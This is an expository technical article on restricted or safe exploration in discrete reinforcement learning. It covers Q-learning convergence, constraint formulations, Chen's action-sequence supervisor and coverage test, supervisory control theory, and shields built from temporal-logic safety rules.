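# Restricted exploration in discrete reinforcement learning: keeping an agent within behavioural limits while it learns

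## Trial-and-error learning under behavioural restrictions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow them. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to explore by trying different actions, including some that look poor on present evidence. A bad action is harmless in a simulator but can do lasting damage on a physical robot or in a power grid, so operators may want to rule out some behaviour while the agent is still learning. Research on restricted exploration studies how an agent can learn under such limits, how reliably it stays within them, and how good a policy it can still find. The simplest setting for this research has a finite number of states and actions.

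*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda, called the problem "safe exploration" and judged it arguably the most studied on its list. It noted that common exploration rules such as epsilon-greedy, which picks a random action some fixed fraction of the time, make no attempt to avoid danger. Engineers often hard-code overrides, but these work only when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) distinguish safe exploration, which requires every policy the agent uses during learning to be safe, from ordinary safe reinforcement learning, which requires a safe final policy.

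### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

The standard model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ that makes later rewards count for less. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The return is the discounted total of the rewards, $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$, and an optimal policy maximises the expected return.

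The Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

An agent with the right Q-value for every state–action pair needs nothing else, since in each state it can take the action with the highest one. Where $P$ and $r$ are known, a computer can solve the equation directly. Q-learning, the algorithm of Watkins and Dayan, does without $P$. The agent keeps a table of estimates and, after each step, changes the entry for the pair it has just tried:

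$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha_t\Big[r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\Big].$$

The bracketed term is a new estimate that combines the reward just received with the best current entry at the next state. The step size $\alpha_t$ sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. All other entries stay the same.

The policy the agent learns takes the action with the highest entry in each state. This can differ from the behaviour policy, which *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) defines as the policy the agent follows to collect experience. They can differ because the update uses the highest entry in the next state, whatever the agent does there. A designer can therefore limit what the agent does, seemingly without changing what it learns.

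The catch lies in the conditions for convergence. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the theorem in its usual form. In a finite discounted MDP with bounded rewards, the estimates converge to $Q^*$ with probability one if the agent visits every state–action pair infinitely often and the step sizes at every pair satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions,

$$\sum_t\alpha_t(s,a)=\infty,\qquad \sum_t\alpha_t(s,a)^2<\infty.$$

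The first condition lets an entry move any distance from a bad starting value. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for random noise to die out. A step size of $1/n$ at the $n$-th visit satisfies both.

The visiting requirement is persistent exploration, meaning that the agent tries every state–action pair infinitely often. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, note that the first Robbins–Monro condition already contains this requirement, because only visits to a pair add terms to its sum of step sizes. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) points out that this sum is empty for a pair the agent can never reach, so no choice of step sizes can satisfy the condition. The same paper notes that the condition can also fail when the agent can stay in some set of states for ever, because an epsilon-greedy agent may never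 leave that set and so visit pairs outside it only finitely many times.

### What a ban does to the estimates

A small grid example shows the damage. The agent moves one cell up, right, down or left, and stays in place if it tries to cross the border. It receives points when it enters a cell. The episode ends when it reaches either prize, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
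|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | open | open | open | open |
| Lower row | 3 points | start | forbidden | 10 points |

With no restriction, the best plan is to go right twice. The first move earns nothing and the second earns 10, discounted once, for a return of 9. Suppose the designer disables both moves that lead into the forbidden cell and initialises all estimates to zero. The entry for "right" at the start has a true value of 9, but it stays at zero because an entry changes only when the agent tries that action in that state. The agent learns the detour through the upper row (up, right, right, down), which is worth $0.9^3\times 10=7.29$.

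The error spreads to pairs the agent does try. Moving down at the start leaves the agent in place because the border blocks it, so the true Q-value of that move is $0.9\times 9=8.1$. But the agent's highest entry for the start settles at 7.29, so its entry for "down" settles at about 6.56. A ban can also prevent the agent from trying pairs that are not themselves banned. If the designer also closed the passage between columns 2 and 3 in the upper row, the agent could not try any pair in the right half of the grid.

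Q-learning still works correctly under these restrictions, but it solves a different problem. Removing the disabled moves from the table leaves a smaller MDP in which the agent can visit every remaining state-action pair, so the convergence theorem holds again and the estimates converge to that MDP's Q-values. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, attributes the difficulty to bans that hold at a state on every visit, and proposes bans that depend on the actions by which the agent arrived, which may leave every pair open on some visit.

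### Kinds of restriction

The simplest restriction is a set of forbidden states or actions. The designer may specify the set in advance, or the agent may have to discover it, which is harder. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) study the harder case in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Each state has a safety value that must stay above a threshold, and the agent gets only noisy measurements of that value, as a rover might when exploring unmapped terrain.

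Some rules concern the order of actions instead. One of Chen's examples is a wheeled robot whose faulty motor drive is more likely to fail after two right turns in a row. Each turn is harmless by itself, so whatever enforces the rule has to record the last action, which the MDP state might not contain.

When outcomes are random, it may be impossible to guarantee that an agent never behaves unsafely, so designers instead limit a quantity such as the probability of a violation. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven formulations and the relations between them. One limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode. Another assigns a cost to each step and limits the expected total, which gives a constrained MDP (CMDP). The two are easy to confuse when the cost counts unsafe steps. Suppose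 a policy spends ten steps in an unsafe state in one episode out of a hundred, and none in the others. Its probability of entering an unsafe state is 0.01, and its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1. The expected number can never be smaller than the probability, so limiting the expected number to 0.05 also keeps the probability to at most 0.05. But this policy violates that limit, even though it would satisfy a limit of 0.05 on the probability.

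A performance floor limits poor reward without needing a separate notion of danger. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) assume an acceptable baseline policy and require that the learner's cumulative reward never fall below a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the baseline would have earned. The condition compares expected rewards, given the policies the agent has chosen so far, rather than rewards received, because even the optimal policy can fall below the floor through bad luck. It must hold with high probability.

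If the floor applies to the running total of reward, an agent can use reward from earlier episodes to make up for a very poor one. Suppose the baseline earns 100 per episode and $\alpha$ is 0.1. After nine episodes on the baseline, the agent has earned 900, which is also the floor for ten episodes, so it is allowed to earn nothing in the tenth. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) instead applies the floor to the expected reward of each episode. In a comparable example, the tenth episode would also need an expected reward of about 90.

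### Grades of adherence

The same restriction can be enforced more or less strictly. In the strictest case, the agent is certain to obey it at every step, including the first, which requires knowing in advance what each action might do. Yang and colleagues express this knowledge as an uncertain model, which assigns to each state–action pair a set of possible next states that is guaranteed to include the real one. The agent may take an action only if every state in the set satisfies the constraint and offers another action that meets this same condition. The model doesn't need probabilities, because one bad outcome rules out an action, however unlikely that outcome is.

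The next grade allows a small chance of failure over the whole of learning. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, prove that their agent keeps every state it visits above the safety threshold with probability at least $1-\delta$. In their experiments $\delta$ is 0.05, so the chance of any violation in an entire run is at most 5 per cent. This is a demanding standard, since even an independent 1 per cent chance of violation at each step would make at least one violation in a thousand steps almost certain.

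Adherence in expectation per episode means that the policy chosen for each episode has an expected cost within the limit, though a particular episode may still exceed it. Murali and colleagues reject this grade of adherence for systems in which a single violation can do damage. That seems right, but this grade may be enough for costs that average out, such as fuel or delay.

Cumulative adherence is looser still. The algorithm may exceed the limit during learning, and the theorem bounds the total excess. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes a signed sum, which permits "error cancellations", from a sum that counts only the excesses. Suppose the limit is 10 and the expected cost alternates between 15 and 5. After a thousand episodes the signed sum is zero, although the agent has broken the limit five hundred times by 5 units each, an excess of 2,500. *Truly No-Regret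 Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that must stay on its track, where extra caution in the next episode does not undo leaving the track in this one. By contrast, if the sum of excesses grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the violation must be low in most episodes.

Many published guarantees apply only to the final policy. Of the online algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list for limits on expected cumulative cost, only DOPE has a safety guarantee during training. The algorithms they list for limits that apply at each step usually have one. For the final policy, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes relaxed feasibility, where the policy may exceed the limit slightly, from strict feasibility, where it may not exceed the limit.

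### Three different optima

The unrestricted optimum is the best policy when one ignores the restriction, and the restricted optimum is the best policy that obeys it. On the grid, these are the direct route, worth 9, and the detour, worth 7.29. There is a third optimum when the agent does not know beforehand what the restriction forbids.

Suppose each cell has a safety score and the agent must avoid cells that score below zero. Every open cell scores 1 and the forbidden cell scores −1, but the agent can measure a cell's score only by standing on it. The designer knows that the four cells in columns 1 and 2 are safe and that neighbouring scores differ by at most 2, the tightest bound that holds here. From a cell that scores 1, the agent can infer only that each neighbouring cell scores at least −1. It therefore cannot prove that the upper cell of column 3 is safe, although it is, and never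 goes there. The best it can do is step left and collect 3 points.

| Optimum | First move | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted optimum | right | 9 |
| Restricted optimum | up | 7.29 |
| Best policy in the safely explorable region | left | 3 |

Turchetta and colleagues define this region exactly. Starting from a set of states known to be safe, they repeatedly add each state that passes three tests: the agent can infer its safety from measurements inside the current set, can reach it in one step, and can return from it through states also certified as safe. The last test keeps the agent out of dead ends. A similar gap appears when the search runs over policies. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the set of safe policies may be split into disconnected pieces. A learner that makes only safe updates can then explore only one piece, and the paper's near-optimality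 result covers only that piece. On the grid, the part of the loss given by the difference between 7.29 and 3 arises because the agent doesn't know which cells are forbidden. With a complete list of them, it could take the detour at once.

The kind of restriction also affects which optimal policy the agent should aim for. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) notes that a performance floor constrains the learning algorithm, whereas a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) constrains the optimal policy. The unrestricted optimum earns at least as much as any baseline, so it always meets the performance floor and remains a valid target, but it may well break a CMDP's cost limit.

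### What a guarantee has to state

The claim that an agent explores safely and finds the optimal policy can be checked only if it specifies the restriction, how strictly the agent adheres to it, which optimum is meant and what assumptions are made. For example, an agent that settles for 3 points on the grid is optimal within the region it can safely explore, but scores two thirds less than the unrestricted optimum.

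The assumptions are the easiest of the four parts to overlook, but every theorem of this kind needs some. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent with no model can learn about unsafe transitions only by making them. Turchetta and colleagues call the task hopeless unless the agent starts somewhere safe. Three of the results above combine the four parts in very different ways.

| Work | Restriction | Adherence | Optimum | Main assumptions |
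|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murali and colleagues | Safety value above a threshold in every visited state | At every step, with high probability over the whole run | Near the best policy confined to safe, reachable states | Known deterministic transitions; safe starting set; known bound on how fast reward and safety vary between states |
| Garcelon and colleagues | Running total of expected reward close to a baseline's | At all times, with high probability | Unrestricted optimum, measured by regret | Known baseline policy; every state reachable under any policy |
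| Chen | Forbidden sequences of actions | Certain at every step | Unrestricted optimum, if the rule passes a test | Known deterministic environment, needed for the test |

The regret in the second row is the total reward the agent loses during learning, compared with following the chosen optimum from the start. The test in the third row determines whether the agent can still reach every state–action pair without breaking a rule about sequences.

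## Restricting sequences of actions while preserving the unrestricted optimum

On the small grid, a permanent ban on one move kept the agent from learning the best route. Such a ban is static, because it disables an action in a state on every visit. Chen uses dynamic bans, which disable an action in a state only after certain sequences of actions have brought the agent there.

Suppose the agent must never move right twice in a row. If it enters a cell by moving right, it cannot move right next, but if it enters the same cell from above, it can. Over many visits, it can try every move from that cell without breaking the rule. Q-learning can use the permitted visits to learn the value of moving right there because, under the Markov assumption, that value does not depend on how the agent reached the cell.

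If this works for every state–action pair, the agent never breaks the rule and still learns the unrestricted optimum. Whether it works depends on the rule and the environment.

### The environment and the rule as automata

Chen models the environment as a deterministic automaton $G$ with a finite set $S$ of states and a finite set $A$ of actions, an initial state, one or more goal states, and a transition function that gives a single next state for each state and action. Every action is available in every state, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. An episode starts in the initial state and ends when the agent reaches a goal. Adding rewards makes this a deterministic MDP.

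As the agent acts, it produces a string of actions, such as "down, right, right". The language of $G$, written $L(G)$, is the set of all strings possible in $G$. Every action is always available, so $L(G)$ contains every finite string of actions. The designer's rule is a smaller set $\mathcal{L}$ of permitted strings.

This set has to be prefix-closed, meaning that every initial part of a permitted string is also permitted. Otherwise the agent could complete some permitted strings only by passing through a forbidden one. The set also has to be regular, meaning that a finite automaton $H$ can recognise it, so a fixed amount of memory is enough to check the rule. For "no two rights in a row", $H$ needs two states. It is in state 0 if the last action was not "right" and in state 1 if it was, and state 1 has no transition for "right".

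*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) gives an example of a constraint that is not regular. On a production line, the number of parts taken out of a buffer must never exceed the number put in. If the buffer can hold any number of parts, no finite memory can keep the count.

### How the supervisor works

Let $l$ be the string of actions the agent has taken so far in the episode, and let $la$ be the same string with action $a$ added. The supervisor enables the actions

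$$\Pi(l)=\{a\in A : la\in\mathcal{L}\}.$$

At each step the supervisor computes this set and the behaviour policy picks an action from it. The agent takes the action, receives its reward and moves to the next state. The supervisor then adds the action to $l$ and computes the next set.

Chen calls a supervisor effective if the strings the agent can produce under it are exactly the strings in $\mathcal{L}$. An effective supervisor therefore prevents every violation and forbids nothing else. The proof that $\Pi$ is effective is by induction on string length. The empty string is in $\mathcal{L}$, and the agent produces it before its first move. Suppose the agent can produce $l$ exactly when $l$ is in $\mathcal{L}$. It can produce $la$ exactly when it can produce $l$ and the supervisor enables $a$, which means that $l$ and $la$ are both in $\mathcal{L}$. Because $\mathcal{L}$ is prefix-closed,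 $l$ is in $\mathcal{L}$ whenever $la$ is, so the agent can produce $la$ exactly when $la$ is in $\mathcal{L}$.

This argument doesn't use the transition function of $G$. The supervisor needs the agent's past actions, but not the states they led to. It doesn't need to store the string of actions, because $H$ reads each action as the agent takes it, and the current state of $H$ determines which actions are allowed next. A designer can therefore build the supervisor without a model of the environment, and the agent will obey the rule from its first step.

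Restricting action sequences works without a model only when the rules are about actions. The designer can't turn a rule about a place, such as "never enter cell 7", into a set of permitted action strings without knowing which strings lead to cell 7.

### Coverage

An effective supervisor may still prevent the agent from trying some state–action pair. Chen therefore defines a property that depends on both the rule and the environment. The language $\mathcal{L}$ covers $G$ if, for every non-goal state $s$ and every action $a$, some string $l$ leads from the initial state to $s$ and both $l$ and $la$ are in $\mathcal{L}$. Every such state–action pair then occurs in some permitted sequence, although many other permitted routes to $s$ may leave $a$ disabled.

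The main theorem is that an effective supervisor preserves the unrestricted optimum if and only if $\mathcal{L}$ covers $G$. Here "preserves the optimum" means that the agent has a positive probability of trying every pair in an episode, so persistent exploration can continue.

For the "if" direction, take a pair $(s,a)$ and a permitted string $l$ of $n$ actions that leads to $s$ and leaves $a$ enabled. The behaviour policy gives every enabled action a positive probability, so the probability that the agent produces $la$ is a product of $n+1$ positive factors and is itself positive. For the "only if" direction, suppose the agent has a positive probability of trying $a$ in $s$. Then it can do so by producing some string $la$. Under an effective supervisor, the agent can produce only permitted strings, so $\mathcal{L}$ covers the pair.

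If the agent explores with a fixed $\varepsilon$, it chooses each enabled action with a probability of at least $\varepsilon/|A|$, so it produces $la$ with a probability of at least $(\varepsilon/|A|)^{n+1}$ in every episode. Over infinitely many episodes, it therefore tries the pair infinitely often. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero fast enough, the agent may try the pair only finitely often, even though the probability is positive in every episode.

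The usual convergence theorem applies once the required visits are guaranteed. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) proves that the theorem holds even when something other than the agent's policy can change the chosen action before it takes effect. For a rule about action sequences in a deterministic environment, coverage determines whether the agent can make the required visits.

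The definition also excludes any rule that permanently bans an action in some state, because no permitted string then contains that state-action pair and coverage fails. It excludes rules that forbid a state for the same reason, since they ban every move into that state. Chen mentions unsafe states as a reason to restrict an agent, but the theorem guarantees the optimum only under rules about the order of actions, which excludes a rule that the agent must never cross a cliff edge.

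### A test on the product of the two automata

There are infinitely many permitted strings, so nobody can check coverage by listing them. Chen instead runs $H$ and $G$ side by side. The product automaton $M=H\|G$ has states $(h,s)$, where $h$ is the memory state of the rule and $s$ is the state of the environment. An action is active at $(h,s)$ if both automata have a transition for it, and $M$ contains only the pairs reachable from the start. For each non-goal state $s$, the test collects the actions that are active at any of its composite states:

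$$\bigcup_{h:\,(h,s)\in M}\Gamma_M(h,s)=A,$$

where $\Gamma_M(h,s)$ is the set of actions active at $(h,s)$. If the equation holds for every non-goal state, $\mathcal{L}$ covers $G$. The reason is that an action $a$ active at $(h,s)$ comes with a string $l$ that leads the product there, and $H$ accepts $la$.

Chen proves only that passing the test is sufficient, but passing is also necessary. Suppose $\mathcal{L}$ covers $G$, and let $l$ be a permitted string that leads to $s$ with $la$ also permitted. After reading $l$, $H$ is in some state $h$, so $(h,s)$ belongs to $M$, and $a$ is active there because $H$ accepts $la$. Therefore, if the test fails, the rule does not cover the environment.

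The product has at most $|S_H|\times|S_G|$ states, where $|S_H|$ and $|S_G|$ are the numbers of states in the two automata, and an ordinary graph search can find them all. For example, a two-state rule on a grid of 16 cells gives at most 32 states. Enforcing several rules at once needs a separate memory for each, and their numbers of states multiply. Ramadge and Wonham warn of the same growth when they combine many components into one model.

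Anyone who runs the test should first remove all transitions out of the goal states. Chen's definition of $G$ includes these transitions even though an episode ends at the goal, so a string can count towards coverage even if it passes through the goal. For example, one of the paper's introductory rules allows "right" only directly after two consecutive "up" moves. On a 4×4 grid with the goal in the lower right corner, the agent could satisfy this rule in the cell two above the goal only by starting from the goal. The definition counts "right" in that cell as covered, but the agent can never try it.

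### Two rules on a 4×4 grid

Chen applies the test to two rules on a grid of 16 cells, numbered row by row from 0 in the upper left corner to 15 in the lower right. The agent starts in cell 0 and the goal is cell 15. The table shows the moves available to the agent in cell 1.

| Rule | Last action | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No two rights in a row | not right | open | open | open | open |
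| No two rights in a row | right | open | disabled | open | open |
| Right only directly after down | not down | open | disabled | open | open |
| Right only directly after down | down | cannot occur in cell 1 | – | – | – |

Under "no two rights in a row", the agent can take every action in cell 1, provided it sometimes arrives there without having just moved right. Chen gives the sequence down, right, up, right, which passes through cells 4, 5 and 1 and ends in cell 2. The sequence right, up, right is shorter. Its middle move runs into the upper border, so the agent stays in cell 1 while the memory of the last "right" clears. Elsewhere on the grid, the agent can clear the memory by moving up and then back down. It can insert such a detour between any two rights, so it can reach every non-goal cell and try every action there, which means the rule covers the grid.

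The bottom row shows how the agent can learn the value of a forbidden sequence. Let the goal pay 10 points and every other move nothing, with a discount factor of 0.9. From the lower left corner, cell 12, the best plan is three rights in a row, worth $0.9^2\times10=8.1$. The supervisor never allows it, but the agent can learn its value piece by piece:

- The agent enters cell 14 from above and moves right into the goal. The entry for that move approaches 10.
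- On another occasion it enters cell 13 from above and moves right into cell 14. The update uses the highest entry there, so the entry for this move approaches 9.
- It moves right from cell 12 into cell 13, and the entry for this move approaches 8.1.

In the step from cell 13 to cell 14, the highest entry belongs to "right", which the supervisor has just disabled. The update must still use this entry, because the estimates no longer converge to the unrestricted Q-values if it takes the maximum over only the actions enabled at that moment.

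Chen leaves the update rule open and says it can be chosen independently of the supervisor's design. That is true of Q-learning but not of SARSA, which bases its update on the next action the agent takes. Under supervision, that action is always an enabled one, so SARSA's estimates reflect the restricted behaviour. Since the unrestricted optimum from cell 12 is to move right three times, an agent that learns it may break the rule once the supervisor is removed.

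Under "right only directly after down", the agent can move right from a cell only if its last action was "down". No downward move ends in the top row, so the agent can never move right from cells 0, 1, 2 or 3. It can move right from every cell in the other rows, because it can enter each of them from above. In the bottom row it can also press down against the border and then move right. The rule does not cover the grid, because four state–action pairs are unreachable.

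### When coverage fails

Failing the test means that some Q-values will be wrong, but not necessarily that the learned policy will be bad. That can depend on a detail of the task. Under "right only directly after down", a good policy never needs the four missing pairs, because from every cell in the top row at least one shortest route to the goal begins by moving down.

Suppose again that the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, with 10 points, and that all entries start at zero. The four untried entries stay at zero, which is below the true value of every other move, so the agent ignores them. All the other entries converge to their correct values, and the learned policy is optimal.

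Suppose instead that the agent loses 1 point on every move, which also favours short routes, and that all entries again start at zero. Every true value is negative, so the four untried entries, still at zero, remain the highest in their cells. If the supervisor is then removed and the agent follows its table, the agent moves right along the top row to the corner and pushes against the wall for ever.

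The two versions differ only in whether the untried entries start below or above the true values. When a rule covers the environment, the starting values do not affect the final result, because the agent eventually corrects them all. If coverage fails, a designer can prevent the second outcome by setting the missing entries very low so that the agent avoids those moves, but the agent may then overlook a better policy, as it did on the small grid.

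### Deadlock and endless episodes

The set $\Pi(l)$ can be empty. Suppose a rule allows each of the four moves only once per episode. After four moves, the supervisor can't enable any more, so the agent is stuck unless it has already reached the goal. Chen calls this deadlock and treats the episode as over. The agent has obeyed the rule up to that point, so an effective supervisor can still lead to deadlock. On the 4×4 grid, the goal is six moves away, so every episode would end in deadlock under this rule.

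A rule can also let the agent try every state-action pair and still lead to deadlock. Suppose the agent may take no further action after moving right and then immediately left. It can still try every pair by routes that avoid this sequence, so the deadlocked episodes do no harm as long as the program handles them correctly. Unlike a goal, which ends the task, a deadlocked state still has valuable moves in the unrestricted problem, and the update has to use the table entries for those moves. If the program treats the state as a goal and assigns it a value of zero, it underestimates the last move.

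A small change to this rule causes a worse problem. If the agent may continue after moving right and then left, but only to the left, it always has an action available and there is no deadlock. But it ends up pressing against the left border, never reaches the goal and never starts another episode. The rule still covers the grid, and in each new episode the agent has a positive probability of trying every pair. Eventually, though, it gets stuck at the border and tries nothing new. The theorem therefore leads to convergence only if episodes keep ending. Limiting the number of steps per episode is enough, as long as the limit allows the sequences that coverage depends on.

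### What the result assumes

Chen names the need for a known environment as a main limitation. The supervisor works without a model, but testing coverage in advance requires $G$, which must be deterministic. The paper suggests one setting where this requirement is reasonable, in which a teacher with a complete model of the task guides a learning agent by restricting its actions. Before training begins, the teacher can check whether the agent can still find the optimal policy under these restrictions.

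An agent without a model can still answer the question as it learns, provided the environment is deterministic. Under supervision it moves through the states of the product $M$, and trying an action once at a composite state shows where that action leads. Once the agent has tried every enabled action at every composite state it has found, it knows all of $M$ and can run the test. The result comes too late to help choose the rule, but it tells the designer whether to trust the table.

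Chen proposes stochastic automata and probabilistic languages as a possible extension to random environments. A simpler approach seems sufficient for coverage, because whether the agent has some chance of trying a pair depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. A designer who knows the possible transitions can combine them with $H$ and run the same test. The supervisor needs no change, since it reads only the actions.

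The theorem also does not cover how fast an agent learns. A rule satisfies its condition even if the agent gets to try some pair only once in a million episodes, so the optimum can be preserved in theory but unreachable in practice. Chen shows which pairs are reachable in the grid examples but reports no learning experiments, so the paper offers no evidence of how long learning would take.

Finally, the supervisor must be able to block every action. The older theory behind Chen's supervisor does not need this assumption.

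### Origins in supervisory control theory

In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham set out a supervisor that restricts a discrete event system to a target language. Such a system changes state when an event occurs, such as a machine breaking down or a message arriving. In their 1989 survey, they define a supervisor as a function that takes the string of past events and returns the set of events that may happen next. Chen adopts this design, with the learning agent as the system under control.

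The older theory divides events into those a supervisor can disable and those it cannot, such as a breakdown. A language is controllable if no event that the supervisor cannot disable can turn a permitted string into a forbidden one. Ramadge and Wonham prove that a supervisor can enforce a non-empty language exactly when the language is prefix-closed and controllable. A language that is not controllable contains a unique largest controllable language, which they describe as its "minimally restrictive" approximation. For finite automata with $m$ and $n$ states, their algorithm finds this approximation in at most $mn$ rounds.

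They illustrate the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door admits only one of the animals, and the supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. The two must never share a room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The resulting supervisor has only two memory states. If the cat leaves its room first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and gives the mouse access only to rooms from which it can return.

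The requirement that the animals can always return is an example of what the theory calls nonblocking, which means that the system can always go on to complete its task. This rules out both deadlock and the endless episodes described above. Chen's theorem doesn't include this condition. If it did, coverage would be enough for convergence without a step limit.

Chen's proof that an effective supervisor exists covers a special case of the older theorem. In *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, Reniers and Cai (2024) give the general result that every language within the system's behaviour is controllable if a supervisor can disable every event. The new part is the question of whether the permitted behaviour still includes every state–action pair, which nobody working in the 1987 theory had reason to ask because it has no rewards and no learner.

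If a rule covers an environment, so does any more permissive rule, because it allows every string the first rule allows. When the environment can make moves that nobody can block, a designer can therefore compute the largest controllable language inside the rule and test whether it covers the environment. If it doesn't, neither does any stricter rule that a supervisor could enforce.

### Earlier and later work

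Chen presents dynamic bans as the novelty of the approach and describes essentially all the earlier methods surveyed in the paper as static. However, two earlier papers that Chen does not cite already used bans that depend on past actions. Chen's work differs from them in aiming to keep the unrestricted optimum and in giving a condition for doing so.

Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, combine a supervisor from control theory with Q-learning. Their agent moves through a grid, collects three items in order and returns to its starting point. It may not turn left twice or right twice in a row, since either would be a U-turn. It can also accidentally drop an item, which the supervisor cannot prevent, and must then put down the other two and pick up all three again in order. After 500,000 episodes of up to 60 steps,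 the agent completed the task about 95 per cent of the time while still exploring a little, and always completed it optimally once exploration was off.

"Optimally" here means optimally among the policies that obey the rule. The agent of Raman and colleagues keeps a separate table of Q-values for each memory state of the rule, and its updates consider only actions that the rule allows next. For cell 12 in the bottom row of the 4×4 grid, this method would learn the value of the best plan that obeys the rule, which is right, down, right, down, right, with each "down" running into the border. The fifth move reaches the goal, so the learned value would be $0.9^4\times10\approx6.56$ instead of 8.1. With the same supervisor, an agent can therefore learn the unrestricted optimum if its table leaves out the rule's memory and its updates take the maximum over all actions, or the restricted optimum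 if the table includes the memory and the updates consider only allowed actions.

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, come closest to testing what happens when an agent learns under a rule about sequences of actions and is then released from it. They trained agents on Atari video games with a rule against moving in the same direction four times in a row. When an agent's preferred action would break the rule, the program substituted the agent's next best choice. The table gives the mean reward per episode, with standard deviations, for an agent with no rule, one that had to obey throughout, and one that had to obey only in training.

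| Game | No rule | Rule in training and evaluation | Rule in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 272 ± 43 | 302 ± 21 | 320 ± 6 |
| Seaquest | 2,250 ± 648 | 1,927 ± 430 | 1,900 ± 502 |
| Space Invaders | 605 ± 45 | 587 ± 59 | 583 ± 51 |

The agents that trained under the rule and were then released did better than the unrestricted agent in Breakout and somewhat worse in the other two games, where the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. These results suggest that a rule about sequences need not ruin learning. They are weak evidence about Chen's theorem, however, because Quint and colleagues used a neural network instead of a table, did not check coverage, and reported the restricted agents at the settings that gave them the highest reward.

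Most related work has pursued other goals. *Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (Oura, Ushio and Sakakibara, 2021) reverses the roles by using reinforcement learning to find a supervisor for an unknown random system in which some events cannot be disabled. The method learns from penalties for unsafe states, so it does not keep the system out of those states while it learns. Like Chen, *RECREG* (2026) deals with safety rules that a finite automaton can express, but it replaces actions that carry too much risk. It proves that its version of the Q-value equation has a unique solution, which is optimal subject to the restrictions on actions.

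*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for State Avoidance in Discrete Event Systems* (2025) also pairs a supervisor with a learning agent, and describes the combination of the two fields as "still in its nascent stages". No published work appears to have extended the coverage theorem or tested it experimentally by December 2026.

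## Blocking every action that could lead to a violation

Chen's supervisor needs no model because it monitors only the agent's own actions. A rule such as "the tank must never overflow" also depends on how the environment responds, and the agent may have to act several steps before a violation would occur. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, where the car has to brake long before it reaches the edge. They propose a shield, a program that blocks every action that could lead to a violation and allows the rest. The designer computes the shield before training from the rule and a model of the environment.

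### From a safety rule to a game

The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". The paper's running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the inflow valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the part of this rule about closing the valve is

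$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{close})\rightarrow(\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big).$$

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

The method handles safety rules, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. "The drone must eventually reach its destination" is not a safety rule, because a drone that has not yet arrived might still do so later. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues note that a shield can still help with such a goal by keeping the agent out of states from which it cannot reach the goal, such as those where too little battery is left.

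Standard algorithms turn a safety rule into a finite automaton with an error state. Unlike Chen's automaton, this one reads both an action and an observation of the environment at each step. For the valve, its states record the current setting and how recently that setting changed.

The model of the environment is a second automaton, called an abstraction. It must cover everything the environment can do, though it may also include behaviour that never happens. For the tank, it records that an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and that 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. It contains no probabilities, and it omits how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn that relationship.

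Running the two automata side by side gives a product model, which has 602 states for the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues treat it as a game in which the agent tries never to reach the error state and the environment may respond in any way the abstraction allows.
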